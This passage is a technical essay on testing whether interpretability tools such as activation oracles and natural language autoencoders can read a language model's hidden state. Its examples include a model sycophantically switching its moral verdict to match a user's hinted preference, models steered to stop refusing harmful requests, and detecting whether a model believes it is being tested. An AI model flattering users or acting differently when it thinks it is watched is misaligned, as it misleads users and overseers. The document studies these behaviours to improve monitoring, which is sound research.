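A better question for an explainer is whether the target is about to answer correctly. Suppose the target has been fine-tuned to give wrong sums to either Bob or Alice, but not both, and receives the same addition problem from each. Nothing in the text gives a reason to expect an error, so a task repeater would predict a correct answer both times. An explainer that relied on a constant trace of the fine-tuning might predict an error both times. Only an explainer that detects whether the habit is active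 should get both right. It has to read the activations before the reply begins, because afterwards the wrong sum would be visible in the text.

The tester could apply the same design to the flight example by training the target to choose Calder Air for flights to Lisbon and Tesmar for flights to Oslo, with both airlines in every list. A constant trace would then include both names whatever the destination. An explainer that relied on this trace could at best guess between them, and would name the right airline about half the time.

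## Keeping the inspected words and changing the state behind them

Fine-tuning lets a tester control the latent state, but every new state needs a training run, and the training may leave a trace that appears whatever the prompt. A tester can avoid both problems by leaving the target's weights unchanged and giving the explainer the same words twice, with a different state behind them each time. The tester can change the state either by editing the text before the inspected words or by altering the activations directly while the target runs.

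### Changing the earlier text

In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli and colleagues built 25 pairs of problems in which one version lacks a fact needed for the solution. For example, one version gives a swimming pool's length and width, and the other gives only its floor area, which doesn't determine the sides. They had the target solve both versions and collected 54 short segments, such as "No, because it's a", that occur naturally in either solution and don't reveal which problem the target is working on. They then gave an activation oracle the activations over the same segment from each version and asked whether information was missing.

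The oracle gave both versions of a problem the same classification in 53 of 54 cases, and it never identified what was missing. It reported missing information in 59% of the complete problems, so its rate on the incomplete ones must have been nearly the same. A tester who had run only the incomplete problems would have seen it report missing information more than half the time, and might have called this a partial success. Random guessing would have classified both versions correctly in about 13 of the 54 pairs, but the oracle did so at most once. It was apparently responding to something the two versions share, and the obvious candidate is the words.

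This failure is evidence against both text inversion and reading the state. An explainer that recovered the whole problem could have noticed the missing measurement by itself, so the oracle seems to have recovered too little of the earlier text to do so.

However, the label describes the problem, so it may not match the target's internal state. If the target never noticed that a measurement was missing, its activations may contain nothing about the gap. AObench, the benchmark from *Building Better Activation Oracles*, has a version of this task that uses questions where the target lacks a key fact but does not recognise this. An explainer that reports the gap on such a question may have inferred it from the recovered text, which a mismatch test should penalise. A tester could fix this by keeping only problems where the target, if interrupted and asked, can tell the complete version from the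 incomplete one, and then confirming with a probe that the difference is present at the inspected tokens.

Jakkli and colleagues also studied points where a reasoning model abandons its line of thought, usually with the word "Wait". They generated 2,000 solutions to arithmetic problems and had a language model pick out turning points where the preceding text did not make the reason obvious. The oracle had to explain why the target was about to backtrack, using activations from the five tokens before the turn, from "Wait" and the full stop before it, or from both together. In one case, the activations covered only "-4006." A judge rated about 10% of the oracle's answers both correct and specific. After the researchers removed answers that a language model could give from the preceding text alone, about 5% remained, from roughly 100 of 2,300 turning points.

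Some of that 5% may come from reading the target's state, but the experiment can't show it. A judge that wrongly accepted one answer in twenty would produce a similar figure, and there is no twin case with a different reason to test whether the oracle's answer would change. The results looked better in a multiple-choice version, where the oracle chose correctly 66% of the time and a model that saw only the inspected words did so 47% of the time. But that version had only 15 questions, so the gap is about three answers, and the comparison model did not see the earlier text.

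A follow-up experiment kept the inspected tokens the same and changed the reasoning before them. The researchers took 15 reasoning traces in mathematics, logic and physics where the oracle had named the right reason for backtracking, and introduced a different mistake earlier in each one. Whenever the oracle correctly updated its answer, the new answer repeated a keyword from just before the inspected tokens. In one trace, the target was checking that 17 × 23 = 391. The original reasoning used the identity $(a-b)(a+b) = a^2 - b^2$, and the edited reasoning checked the last digit instead. The oracle read the tokens ". Wait," in both versions and correctly switched its answer from algebraic identities to digit checking, but the edited text contained "units digit" immediately before those tokens.

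Keeping the inspected words fixed is therefore not enough if the words next to them change, because the oracle's training makes nearby phrases easy to recover. A better design would leave a long stretch of identical text between the edit and the inspected tokens. The tester can force the target to process the same passage after both beginnings, but it has to be a passage the target might have written in either case. Otherwise the target may be in a third state, in which it is reading text it would not have written. To check this, the tester can compare the probabilities that the target assigns to the shared passage after each beginning and discard pairs where one is much lower than the other.

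Many of the edits also failed to create the intended state. The target either stopped backtracking or backtracked for a reason unrelated to the edit. A tester who assumed each edit had worked would have marked the oracle wrong for reporting what the target was actually doing. Edited traces need the same behavioural checks as any other mismatch case, and a tester should expect to discard many of them.

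### AObench's sensitivity task

AObench turns the idea into a standard task called "Not Just Reading Tokens". The explainer receives activations over the same tokens from different earlier contexts, and the task checks whether its answers differ meaningfully. Bauer and colleagues consider it a relatively clean test of whether an oracle uses information specific to the activations. They report that their revised training improved results on it significantly. That training combines new questions about the target's reasoning, context prediction on the target's own text, activations from five adjacent layers, and a stronger insertion of those activations. Together, the changes raised the overall AObench score from 0.244 to 0.435, but that score covers eleven tasks, so it doesn't show how much of the gain was on this task.

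An oracle could improve on this task without reading the state any better. The original oracles often gave vague answers, such as "the model is working through a calculation", which fit almost any context and so stay the same when the context changes. The revised training made answers more specific, and specific answers differ more often between contexts, even when their details are wrong or invented. As with the random-seed reporter in the Alignment Research Center's discussion, the answer has to change in the right way, so a pair should count as a pass only if each answer fits its own context and not the other. Running the explainer several times on the same activations would also help, since two contexts are distinguishable only if answers vary more between them than between repeated runs.

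This matters even more in training. Bauer and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with a reward that included a "swap test", which checks whether the answer changes when the activations come from a meaningfully different context. The reward also depended on whether the answer was specific and not clearly wrong, so variation alone would not have earned the full reward. Performance rose on some evaluations and fell on others, and they aren't confident that the resulting oracle is more useful. They attribute this to the judge, which could not reliably tell good answers from bad ones.

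### Why a pass still allows text recovery

Because the earlier text differs between contexts, an explainer could still pass this test by text inversion, even when the shared passage is long and scoring requires the right answer for each context.

The activations almost certainly contain the information the tool would need. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) builds on a theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues. It shows that, under assumptions ordinary language models should satisfy, two different prompts almost surely can't produce the same activation at any token position. So the phrase "That means we only need to" will have different activations after different problems, even if the difference is tiny.

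Nikolaou and colleagues also provide an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers a prompt from its activations. It tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position until one reproduces the recorded activation, fixes that token, and moves on to the next position. Mishra and colleagues recovered the original prompts this way on all three of their models. SipIt needs the activations at every position. An explainer that reads five tokens in the middle of a solution doesn't have these, so in practice its reconstruction will be much rougher, but it may still be enough to show that a problem contained an area where it should have contained two sides.

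If the target model is unmodified, no choice of earlier text can rule out that the explainer recovers that text and infers the state from it, but a tester can make this explanation less likely. Reconstructions from a single activation tend to lose details, so the tester can make the state depend on a detail, such as a digit that decides whether an equation has a solution, and ask the explainer about the digit in a separate question. If the explainer reports the right state on many items where it can't recover the digit, text recovery is an unlikely explanation for its success. This evidence still isn't conclusive, because the explainer might use a detail that it can't state when asked.

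### Adding a concept to the activations

Altering the activations removes the earlier text as a source, because the prompt stays exactly the same. The usual method is *activation steering*. The tester records activations on text about a concept and on comparable text without it, and takes the difference as a vector for that concept. While the target processes an unrelated prompt, the tester adds the vector at a chosen layer. In the version used by Bazzani and Mossing, the change at every token position is

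$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, m\, v$$

where $v$ is the concept vector scaled to length 1, $m$ is the median length of the target's activations at that layer, and $\alpha$ sets the strength.

Jakkli and colleagues tried this with a vector for pirates, at strengths from 0 to 1. At each strength they asked the oracle five questions, including "What is the model thinking about?" and "Is the model behaving strangely?" At 0.15 the target's text was nearly identical to what it wrote without steering, and a language model given only this text found no difference, but the oracle detected a shift. By 0.5 the target's text had fully shifted. At 1.0 it collapsed into a string of fours, and the oracle returned nothing.

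The result at 0.15 is some of the better evidence for activation oracles, since the prompt did not mention pirates and the reply showed no sign of them. But the test was also about as easy as such a test can be. The oracle's training data included LatentQA, which has examples of targets told to imitate a pirate, and *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* lists detecting subtle steering among tasks close to the oracle's training. A stronger test would use many concepts in random order.

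Bazzani and Mossing's test of natural language autoencoders comes closer to this. They steered the target on 48 documents, using vectors for 58 concepts. They dropped the concept of xylophones because its vector didn't make the target talk about xylophones, a sensible check that a vector carries its intended meaning. A language model judged whether the autoencoder's description was noticeably about the concept. With the vectors added at layer 12, the baseline autoencoder mentioned the concept more reliably when it read layer 12 or 18 than when it read layer 24, the layer it was trained on.

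An explainer that reads the layer where the tester added the vector receives the ordinary activation plus the vector itself. Success there shows that the explainer can put an inserted vector into words, but it is little evidence about the target, which hasn't yet processed the vector. An explainer that reads several layers later can name the concept only if the concept survived the target's own processing. A tester should add the vector at an early layer, read from a later one, and report both layers.

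Bazzani and Mossing also gave an improved autoencoder 50 more rounds of training, in which a language model rewarded claims that the text supported and penalised false ones. The descriptions became more accurate about the text but mentioned injected concepts less often. One likely reason is that the training discouraged mentions of anything absent from the text. Such mentions are usually false for ordinary text, but they can be correct when the activation has been steered. Training an explainer to be more faithful to the text can therefore make it worse at reporting an internal state that differs from the text.

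An explainer could also pass by treating the concept as part of the text. The pirate vector comes from activations on pirate text, so an explainer that works by text inversion might reconstruct text about pirates from the altered activation and base its answer on that. The answer would be right and would depend on the activations, but the explainer would not have distinguished what the model was reading from what it was computing. To check for this, the tester can ask the explainer both what the input text is about and what the model is thinking about. If the model is steered towards pirates while reading a recipe, the two answers should differ.

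### Asking a model about its own altered state

The most detailed experiments of this kind question the steered model directly, without a separate explainer. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) made concept vectors for 50 random words by recording a model's activations on "Tell me about {word}" and subtracting the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that someone might inject a thought into its activations, added one of the vectors, and asked whether it noticed anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept and then named it correctly. The order matters because a steered model soon starts to write about the concept and could then infer the injection from its own words.

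Success depended heavily on the settings. Claude Opus 4.1 did best when the concept was injected at a layer roughly two thirds of the way through the model with a strength of 2, but even then it succeeded on only about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one.

Lindsey's controls are worth copying in tests of explainers. A concept vector might make a model more inclined to say yes, so Lindsey added the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and yes answers did not become more common. Random vectors were less effective than concept vectors. The model detected none until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and then in only 9 of 100 trials. Lindsey also added a word's vector over the tokens of an unrelated sentence and asked the model either to repeat the sentence or to name the word it was thinking about.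 All the models tested distinguished the sentence from the added word at rates well above chance.

Timing can also serve as a control. Lindsey inserted a word such as "bread" as the model's reply to an unrelated sentence, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model's answers normally described the word as an accident. They more often described it as intended when the vector for "bread" was present before the forced reply, but adding the vector afterwards had no similar effect. An explainer that reports intentions should show the same pattern. If it reports an intention to say "bread" even when the tester adds the vector only after the word, it is reporting the presence of a concept rather than a plan.

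Other models give different results. On Llama-3.1-8B, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that steering made the model more likely to answer yes when asked about an injected thought. But it increased the preference for yes just as much on questions like "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?", so the effect did not come from noticing the concept. By contrast, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports moderate detection rates with no false positives across diverse prompts. Most of its experiments used Gemma3-27B and 500 concepts.

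Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could often detect an injection without being able to identify the injected concept. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". An explainer may have the same limitation. Asking it "Is the model behaving strangely?" tests only whether it can detect an abnormal activation, which a random vector might also produce. The tester should instead score whether the explainer names the concept, and count how often it names each concept when it isn't there, as with the secret word "book" in the Taboo experiments.

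A tool can also name the right concept without showing exactly what the altered state represents. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) discuss evidence that natural language autoencoders can detect when a model believes it is being tested. Steering the model towards or away from this belief shifts the autoencoder's reports in the expected direction. They argue that this shows only that some state tracks the difference between tests and real use. A state that encoded how artificial the prompt looked, or whether it was formatted like a benchmark, would respond in the same way.

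Their objection is right about abstract states such as beliefs. It is weaker for a vector meant to represent pirates, though that vector might represent old-fashioned speech instead. Making a second vector from different examples of the same concept would help, because the two vectors are less likely to share accidental features.

### Copying in a state from another prompt

Instead of adding a concept vector, a tester can copy activations from one run of the target into another. This technique, activation patching, can also verify whether a target uses a state, but here it creates the mismatch between the words and the state. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) uses a related check on a tool that ranks candidate phrases by how well they match an activation. The check keeps the candidates fixed and swaps in a different state to see whether the ranking changes.

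The explainer has to read at a later layer or token than the patched one, where the target has combined the copied state with its actual prompt. Suppose two prompts contain the same list of flights, but one asks for the cheapest and the other for the fastest. The tester copies an activation from the "fastest" run into the "cheapest" run at layer 15. If the explainer reads the activation at that same position and layer, it receives exactly what it would have received from an unpatched "fastest" run, so the patch adds nothing to the test. The tester also has to confirm that the patched target chooses the fastest flight.

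Even then, the copied activation may carry traces of the words "choose the fastest", and an explainer could recover the instruction from them. Patching prevents the explainer from succeeding by recovering the target's own prompt, but not the prompt that supplied the patch. The tester can avoid this problem by copying activations between models that have different weights but see the same prompt, such as the two fine-tuned copies in the earlier flight example. If the tester copies activations from the Calder copy into the control copy and the control starts to choose Calder Air, the explainer has to report a criterion that the prompt doesn't contain. The activations should be fairly compatible because both copies come from the same original model, but the tester would have to check this.

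### States that no prompt produces

The main objection to steering is that it may put the target into a state it would never reach by itself. An explainer's success or failure on such a state might be weak evidence of how well it reads ordinary states. Lindsey lists this as a limitation, since models never encounter injected concepts in training.

Mishra and colleagues give the objection a mathematical form. A function is *surjective* if it reaches every point in its range of possible outputs. They ask whether the function from prompts to activations reaches the steered activations, that is, whether some prompt would produce the same activation without any steering. For a steered activation $\tilde{r}_i$ at position $i$ of one prompt, and an ordinary activation $r'_k$ at position $k$ of another, they prove that

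$$P(\tilde{r}_i = r'_k) = 0$$

Prompts are sequences of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so one can list them all, and each produces a single point in activation space at a given layer and position. That space is continuous, and the listed points fill none of its volume. Moving from one point in an arbitrary direction will therefore almost never land exactly on another. The proof establishes this for random vectors and for differences between two average activations, which is what concept vectors usually are.

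The proof requires smooth functions inside the model's layers, such as GELU, and weights that began as random draws and went through a finite number of training steps. It treats activations as exact real numbers, whereas computers round them. Most importantly for testing explainers, it concerns exact equality, so the theorem applies even to a push far too small to change anything the target writes. It therefore doesn't establish whether a steered state is strange enough to matter, and Mishra and colleagues leave open how close steered activations come to natural ones.

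Their experiments provide more evidence on this, though only for three models with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. They steered each model to stop refusing harmful requests or to adopt an evil persona, using ten prompts for each. SipIt failed on the steered activations at the first token every time, because no token produced an activation close to the recorded one. It failed the same way on a model whose weights they had stored at lower precision. When they instead chose the token whose activation was closest at each position, they recovered the original prompt exactly in most cases, even with strong steering.

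This last result is encouraging for the use of steering as a test. It suggests that the text closest to a steered activation is still the text the target received, so an explainer that looked for the closest text would report the stated task and fail the test. But a trained explainer might measure closeness differently, giving the added direction much more weight than the rest of the activation, and so reconstruct text about pirates.

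Similar behaviour doesn't guarantee a similar internal state. Mishra and colleagues also tried to make one model comply with harmful requests by putting up to 64 examples of compliance in the prompt. This often worked with 32 or 64 examples, but the activations moved further from those produced by steering as the number of examples grew. So a tester who steers a model to flatter users, for example, can't assume that its internal state resembles that of a model that flatters them without steering.

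Patching reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A copied activation is natural because a real prompt produced it. But Mishra and colleagues prove that even if a steered activation exactly matches another prompt's at one position, the activations at the next position will almost surely differ. The same reasoning applies to a patch, because later activations are computed from a mixture of the copied activation and the original text. Avoiding this would require replacing the whole history, which would amount to running the other prompt.

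In practice, the size of the change probably matters more than exact reachability. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that moving activations outside their usual region forces later layers to process inputs that did not occur in training, which can make the output incoherent. A change that is too small has no effect. The size that works may also vary between samples, so a single setting for the whole test can be too small for some and too large for others.

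A tester can measure how far the steering moves an activation and compare this with the distance between ordinary activations on different prompts. The tester can also train a probe on unsteered text about the concept and check that it recognises the steered state. If it doesn't, the vector has probably not recreated the intended state. Passing these checks would make an explainer's success on steered activations more relevant to ordinary use, but the best evidence would be that it also succeeds when the target reaches the state without steering. A failure on steered activations alone could just mean that the explainer handles unusual inputs badly.

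### Telling the model to think of something else

A tester might be able to create a natural mismatch between a model's words and its internal state by asking for one. Lindsey told models to write out a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and measured how closely the activations over the sentence matched the vector for that word. The match was stronger when models were told to think about the word than when they were told not to, but in both cases it was above the baseline for unrelated words. In Claude Opus 4.1, the match faded to that baseline by the final layer, so the word had practically no effect on the output.

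The target does seem to have a latent state here that its visible text doesn't show, and no artificial vector is needed to create it. But the design is a weak test of explainers because the prompt contains the word "aquariums". An explainer that recovers the prompt will find the answer there, and one that recovers only a little of it may still find "aquariums", since it is the most unusual word. Lindsey suggests that attention carries earlier words in the prompt to later tokens fairly indiscriminately, which would explain why the word is present even when the model is told to avoid it.

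Using "don't think about aquariums" as the twin doesn't solve the problem. Both prompts contain the word, so an explainer can't pass just by repeating it, but it can still tell the prompts apart by recovering their different instructions. Replacing the word with a clue, such as "think about the place where people keep tropical fish", only adds the step of solving the clue.

The tester could instead let the target choose, with an instruction like "think of an animal while you copy this sentence". The prompt then doesn't name the animal, but the tester doesn't know the answer in advance either, and would need probes for many animals to find out which one the target represents. An explainer built from the same model might also pick the same animal without reading the target's internal state, particularly if the model tends to pick an obvious one, such as an elephant.

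An instructed silent task is still useful as an easy preliminary check. An explainer can arrive at "aquariums" either by reading the state or by recovering the prompt, so if it can't produce the word even when a probe finds it at the inspected tokens, there is little reason to build harder cases for that explainer.

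## Using cases where the model departs from the task by itself

A steered or fine-tuned target may be in a state that no ordinary model would reach. A tester can avoid this by using an unmodified model's mistakes. Every wrong answer is a potential mismatch case, because the prompt implies one answer and the model is about to give another. An explainer that reads the target's state should give the wrong answer, not the correct one it would get by recovering the question and solving it.

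Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, give a good example using a word problem. Bailey receives an allowance of $5 a week for eight weeks and ends up with $100, and the question is how much she started with. The correct answer is 100 − 40 = 60. The small model they studied answered 140, apparently because it added the 40 instead of subtracting it.

### Collecting and checking wrong answers

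The tester samples the target many times on each problem and keeps the problems where the target gives the same wrong answer almost every time, say 27 times out of 30. If the wrong answers vary, the reply depends partly on random sampling after the inspected activation, and there may be no single answer for the explainer to report. The target must answer immediately, because written reasoning would reveal the mistake, and the tester must take the activations before the first token of the answer. The tester then asks the explainer which answer the target is about to give and how the target is working it out.

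The output is enough to label the target's answer, but labeling its method requires edited prompts. If an edit raises Bailey's allowance to $6, a target that adds will answer 148 and a target that subtracts will answer 52. Several such edits should establish whether the target adds or subtracts.

To make a matched twin, the tester can reword the problem slightly until the target gets it right, perhaps by mentioning that Bailey's savings grew over the eight weeks. The correct answer is still 60, so an explainer that solves the problem itself will answer 60 for both versions, while one that reads the target's state has to answer 140 for the original and 60 for the twin.

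The question needs to ask for the target's answer, because the activations may also carry the correct answer. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave a small Gemma model three-digit additions such as 327 + 471. They chose 800 sums, half of which the model got right, and trained probes on the activation at the equals sign. Some probes predicted the first digit of the model's answer, and others predicted the first digit of the correct answer. In the last layers, the best probes of each kind were over 90% accurate. Even if all their errors fell on the sums the model got wrong, each would still have been right on at least 80% of those, so the activation carried information about both answers for most of the wrong sums.

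A probe might have learned to add the two numbers itself. Sun and colleagues checked this at layer 5, where probes could already read the digits of both numbers with 88 to 100% accuracy. A probe that could add should have predicted the sum there, but the sum became readable only in much later layers. The researchers cautiously conclude that the model has already computed partial and noisy information about the result, which the probes refine. An explainer that mentions the correct answer when the target is wrong may therefore be reporting information that is present in the target, even though it has not answered the question.

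### Mathematics in a single forward pass

A July 2026 study tested whether natural language autoencoders can describe this kind of silent calculation. The researchers had three open models immediately answer about 900 competition problems for school students, so the models had to do all their work in a single forward pass, meaning one run through their layers with no written steps. The autoencoder described the activation at the last token before the answer, taken from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Language model judges then compared this description with what the model went on to write.

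Gemma 3 27B got only 15% of the problems right and Llama 3.3 70B got 18%, so both may have been guessing on many of the harder ones. The results for the 123 easiest problems are more informative. Each model got 45 of these right and 78 wrong. (The descriptions for the third model, Qwen2.5 7B, were of little use.)

| What the description does | Gemma, correct output | Gemma, wrong output | Llama, correct output | Llama, wrong output |
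|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the output | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| Singles out the output | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| Hints at steps that could lead to it | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| Resembles a chain of reasoning | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

"Singles out" means that a reader of the description could tell with reasonable confidence which answer was coming. A mention is much weaker evidence, because the descriptions often list several numbers. For example, one problem asked how many cans of soup a person could buy for a dollar at 24 cents each, and Gemma's description suggested both "4" and "41".

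Gemma's descriptions singled out none of its 78 wrong outputs. If the true rate were 5%, zero would occur less than one time in fifty, so these descriptions are not a reliable way to learn what Gemma is about to get wrong. The result doesn't show that the explainer was solving the problems itself. An explainer that solved them well would have mentioned the correct answer about as often whether or not Gemma got it right. When Gemma was wrong, its descriptions mentioned the correct answer only 24% of the time, less often than they mentioned Gemma's own wrong output. But the explainer started as a copy of Gemma and presumably finds the same problems hard, so it could have recovered a problem, attempted it and made the same mistake.

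The gap in the third row of the table also has at least two explanations. Wrong outputs are harder to predict, and a description that doesn't predict the output is unlikely to contain steps leading to it. The researchers therefore looked only at the descriptions, across the full dataset, that singled out Gemma's output. Among these, 90% hinted at intermediate steps when the output was correct and 46% did when it was wrong. This remaining gap would appear if the explainer were inventing the steps, since it is easier to make up a derivation of a right answer than of a wrong one, but it would also appear if Gemma had guessed more often on the problems it got wrong.

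The evidence of text inversion is stronger for an activation oracle, which the researchers tried on Qwen3-8B with the prompt "What is the model computing? Show each step." When the oracle received the activations over the problem's text, it reliably wrote fluent solutions that reached the correct answer. It seemed to do this just as often when the target's own answer was badly wrong. A fluent, correct solution from this oracle is therefore no evidence that the target worked through it. The oracle might occasionally have picked up a correct calculation that the target made and failed to use, but whole solutions are unlikely to have come from this source, since the autoencoders detected barely any reasoning in those activations.

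When the oracle received only later activations, it sometimes solved a different problem. In one case, the target had to find the smallest number of teams of at most eight that could hold 128 students, and it correctly answered 16. The oracle described dividing 32 people into groups of eight, which gives 4, and the judges still gave this answer the highest grade for coherence.

### Why a good reconstruction does not settle the matter

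Autoencoders have a built-in score, the reconstruction loss. If real descriptions had a lower loss than any guess based on the problem's text, they would have to contain more than such a guess. The researchers tested this by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 invent descriptions from the problem statements, with real descriptions of other problems as style examples. A single invented description usually had a higher loss than the real one, but the best of ten had a loss just as low.

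This means the loss can't be used as evidence that a description reports hidden reasoning, because a description that doesn't draw on such reasoning can match that loss. It doesn't show that the real descriptions are invented. The comparison also slightly favours the invented descriptions, because picking the best of the ten requires the real activation. But that choice conveys at most about three bits of information, so the chosen description is still mostly a guess from the text.

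The reconstructions were also too coarse to track the details that determine an answer. In the soup problem, the researchers varied the price of a can and compared the autoencoder's reconstructions with a constant guess, the average activation over all the prices. The constant guess was closer to the actual activations for all three models, although Gemma's descriptions reflected some of the price differences. An autoencoder can explain most of the variance in activations over ordinary text and still miss a price change from 24 cents to 30.

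Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured this insensitivity by using the reconstructor to rank descriptions. It ranked an activation's own description above the descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was a fluent copy of the same description with one claim falsified, it ranked the original higher only 60.2% of the time. With 35 pairs and a standard error of 6.7 points, this is barely distinguishable from chance. The false claims were about the content of a conversation, and Denamganaï notes that claims about the model's own processing remain untested. Still, if the score is barely sensitive to a false statement about the text, it is unlikely to be sensitive to "60" replacing "140" in a description of a calculation.

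*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) attributes this weakness to the training objective, which checks only that a description contains enough information to regenerate the activation. Lek and colleagues found that such training made descriptions more useful for predicting the target's behaviour but also increased the number of unsupported details. They propose training on the whole distribution of activations that fit a description, and report that this keeps the gains in usefulness while limiting the increase in unsupported details.

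### An oracle that repeats the same numbers

Jakkli and colleagues had earlier given Qwen3-32B arithmetic problems with no room for written reasoning and directly asked an activation oracle to predict the model's answer before the model wrote it. The oracle received activations over either the whole prompt or only the formatting tokens that open the reply. In both conditions it kept producing the same few numbers, and "10" and "12" came up for every problem, whether the true answer was 138 or −8369.

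This failure is evidence against both text inversion and reading the state. An explainer that had recovered the problem from the full prompt and done even rough arithmetic would not have answered 12 when the answer was −8369. If the explainer had not kept repeating 12, a tester might have mistaken an occasional correct "12" for a success, which is a good reason to use problems whose answers vary widely.

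But the oracle may have had more information than its answers suggest. Jakkli and colleagues note that a fixed bias towards certain numbers could have hidden the right one even if it ranked high among the oracle's candidates, and they didn't test for this. A tester could compare the probability that the oracle gives to "138" on activations from the problem with that answer and on activations from another problem. The target also may not have computed the answer by the layer that the oracle read, which was halfway through the model. In the smaller model that Sun and colleagues studied, the digits of a sum were still not clearly separated at layer 15 of 26.

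The number task in AObench is easier. The explainer must identify the numbers involved in an equation from the activations over that equation, so it can pass by recovering the text. A good score on this task would not contradict Jakkli and colleagues' result.

### When the target follows the user's preference

A model can also depart from its task without making a calculation error. Jakkli and colleagues collected about 200 everyday moral dilemmas where Qwen3-32B reliably changed its verdict from A to B when the prompt hinted that the user preferred B. Its written reasoning argued for B without mentioning the user. This sycophancy is a good example of a mismatch case because the stated task is to judge the dilemma, but the user's preference decides the verdict.

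The test used ten prompts with a hint and ten without. The oracle answered questions such as "Is this answer influenced by the user?" from activations at various positions. It showed little sign of detecting the influence at most positions, and its best result, from the target's entire reply, was an AUC of 0.60. When it read only the activations from the tokens just before the verdict, it also failed to predict whether the verdict would be A or B (AUC 0.55).

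In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer and colleagues instead attribute the near-chance results of Jakkli and colleagues largely to poor calibration. Oracles built on Qwen models tend to answer "No" whatever the question, which keeps their accuracy close to chance even when they assign "Yes" a higher probability on the items where it is correct than on the others. On a related sycophancy task, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUC of 0.83.

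This explains their own 0.50 well, but it doesn't easily explain the 0.60, which was already an AUC. An AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A constant lean towards "No" lowers every score equally, so it doesn't change their order or the AUC. Calibration could still be responsible if Jakkli and colleagues calculated the AUC from the oracle's yes-or-no answers instead of the probabilities behind them. The AUC would then be the average of the accuracies on the two groups, and an oracle that always answered "No" would get 0.5.

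The test's small size is a simpler explanation. With ten items in each group, an AUC of 0.60 has a 95% margin of roughly 0.25 either way, so a true value of 0.83 is just within range. The experiments may also have differed in their targets and in the positions inspected. The two results are therefore compatible, and the evidence that the oracle can't detect sycophancy is weak.

The evidence that an oracle can do this is not much stronger, because it could have reached a high AUC by recovering information from the text. In the original test, only one group of prompts contained a hint, and only that group led to the verdict B. An oracle could have separated the groups by recovering the hint or by noticing which side the reasoning favoured. A better test would put a hint in every prompt and compare targets that change their verdict because of it with targets that would have given the same verdict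 anyway, much like the comparison between followed and ignored instructions. The oracle would then have to detect whether the hint changed the verdict.

### Reasoning traces behind wrong answers

To score an explainer's account of a wrong answer, the tester needs to know how the target reached that answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe developed a way to find this out for latent reasoning models such as Coconut, which reason in vectors. Using arithmetic word problems, they studied Coconut and a similar design, CODI, each built on two small language models.

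Their method decodes each vector into words with the logit lens and treats the top-ranked whole number as the result of a step. It then searches for combinations of earlier numbers that would produce this result and tests each candidate by editing the prompt. In one problem, Ali has 22 medals and Izzy has 5 fewer, and one of the vectors decodes to 17. The obvious step is 22 − 5, but 5 + 22 − 10 also fits because the prompt contains a 10. When the researchers changed the 5 to a 6, the decoded number became 16, as expected if the step was 22 − 5. The other candidate would have given 18. They made three edits per candidate, and a full reasoning trace counts as verified if all of its steps pass.

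For Coconut built on GPT-2, this gave a verified trace for 93% of correct predictions when only one successful edit per step was required, and for 67% when all three had to succeed. The rate for wrong predictions was up to 62 percentage points lower. Overall, Dilgren and Wiegreffe found verified traces for most correct predictions but only a minority of incorrect ones, though Coconut did considerably worse when built on a larger model. They suggest that the models skip steps on the problems they get wrong, which may be why they miscalculate.

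If a target model often reaches wrong answers without an orderly calculation, even a perfect explainer would describe coherent reasoning less often on those problems. The gap between 76% and 14% may then reflect Gemma's own processing as well as the explainer's weaknesses. The comparison with Gemma is only suggestive, because Coconut and CODI were trained on worked solutions, which may have made their steps unusually easy to decode.

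A related search looked for the correct solution in the vectors behind wrong answers. It found all the steps in 24 to 36% of cases when numbers from the question were allowed as inputs. The best of five solutions borrowed from other problems appeared in only 2 to 8% of cases. When the correct solution was present, an incorrect one was present more strongly. In Bailey's case, the vectors ranked 140 first and 60 several places lower. This agrees with Sun and colleagues' finding that a model can represent both answers.

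Dilgren and Wiegreffe do not claim that the target uses the traces they find, and only an intervention on the vectors could show that it does. A tester who wants reliable labels will also probably have to discard most wrong answers, because no trace can be verified for them. The wrong answers that remain are probably easier for an explainer than typical errors, since a simple tool has already decoded them.

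### Whether the target has settled on an answer

An explainer can't report an answer that the target hasn't reached yet. In the single-pass mathematics study, the researchers trained linear probes to predict the first token of Gemma's output. The probes were about 80% accurate at the last layer. At the layer the autoencoder read, they were no more accurate than always guessing "1", which is right 35% of the time. The researchers had little data for these probes and call the result tentative. If it is right, Gemma's wrong answers may not have been in the activations the autoencoder read, and the result of zero out of 78 would be weak evidence about the explainer.

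It would then be harder to explain how the descriptions singled out 42% of the correct outputs at that same layer. Gemma may settle on an answer at an earlier layer when it can solve the problem, or the explainer may have worked out those answers itself. In one problem, the description clearly pointed to the correct answer, 11, but Gemma wrote 19. The description doesn't show whether the explainer found 11 by itself or Gemma favoured 11 at that layer and switched to 19 in a later one.

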